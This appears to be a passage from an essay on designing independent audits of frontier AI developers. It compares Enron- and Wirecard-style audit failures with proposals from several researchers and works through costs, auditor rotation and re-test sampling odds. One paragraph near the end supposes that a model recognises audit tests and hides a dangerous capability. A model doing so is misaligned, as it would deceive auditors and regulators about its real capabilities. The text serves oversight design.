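Hadfield and Clark are more concerned about who decides what counts as safe. Engineers could write standards for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. Many choices about AI involve political trade-offs, and they don't think private standards bodies should make those choices. Their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), proposes that governments set the outcomes and require developers, which would include Clark's own company, to buy regulatory services from competing private firms. Competition might attract talented people to the work, but it could also reward leniency, as it did for auditors.

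| What went wrong | Proposal that addresses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen's Houston office had a lot to lose if Enron left | A regulator chooses the auditor, or a central fund pays it (Raji and colleagues) | The auditor may still need the developer's goodwill |
| EY accepted letters from Wirecard's trustee | Auditors repeat the developer's tests and inspect its records (Brundage and colleagues) | Sampling can miss a secret model |
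| FREP depended on Wirecard's cooperation | Public bodies help run the most sensitive tests (Stein and colleagues) | Governments may not find enough experts |
| No independent body inspected Andersen's work | A body like the PCAOB has a second auditor repeat audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Both auditors may use the same flawed test |
| Authorities disputed who should supervise Wirecard AG | Every developer must buy regulatory services (Hadfield and Clark) | Developers may prefer a lenient provider |
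| BaFin filed a complaint against reporters | A safe harbour for good-faith testing (Brundage and colleagues) | It doesn't protect people who only publish criticism |

### A worked example

Suppose a country has ten frontier developers and adapts the Gujarat design for them:

1. Each developer pays a compulsory fee into a common fund, and the law requires it to give its auditor access.
2. A public office assigns each developer a lead auditor for three years, drawn at random from qualified firms with no stake in it. The lead auditor brings in specialists, for example in biology or hacking.
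3. The auditors run their own tests, read internal records and choose which employees to interview. Where possible, they confirm facts with outsiders such as cloud providers.
4. A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests each year on a saved copy of the same model. The first team doesn't know in advance which tests it will choose.

The three-year term is a compromise between giving auditors time to understand a complicated company and limiting the risk that they become too friendly with it. Research on rotation is mixed.

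Ten audits at $2 million each, twice the minimum Brundage and colleagues estimate for level 2, would cost $20 million a year. Repeating tests for $500,000 per developer would add $5 million, and a public office with 20 employees at $300,000 each would add $6 million. The whole industry's oversight would then cost $31 million a year, not much more than the $25 million Enron paid Andersen for a single year's audit. But Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. With 200, the office would cost $60 million and the whole system $85 million.

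A shortage of qualified people might limit audits before a shortage of money does. If each of the ten audits needed ten full-time specialists, they would require 100 people in total. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026, and some of them would have conflicts of interest.

The repeated tests would be good at catching widespread carelessness. Suppose an auditor reports 50 tests and the second team repeats ten at random. If the auditor invented one result, the second team has a 20% chance of repeating that test. With five invented results, the chance of repeating at least one of those tests is 69%, and with ten it's 92%.

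The second team also has to allow for chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on average. If two honest teams each make 100 requests, their refusal rates will differ by more than eight percentage points about once in 20 comparisons. With 1,000 requests each, that margin falls to under three points. Small samples could therefore make an honest auditor look careless or hide a false result.

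If the model recognises the first team's test and hides a dangerous skill, a second team that repeats the test will probably get the same reassuring result. The second team should therefore design some tests of its own. This reduces the risk that both teams fail for the same reason, but makes their results harder to compare.

This design would also miss any model that the developer kept secret or changed after the audit. A national law might not apply to developers abroad. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.
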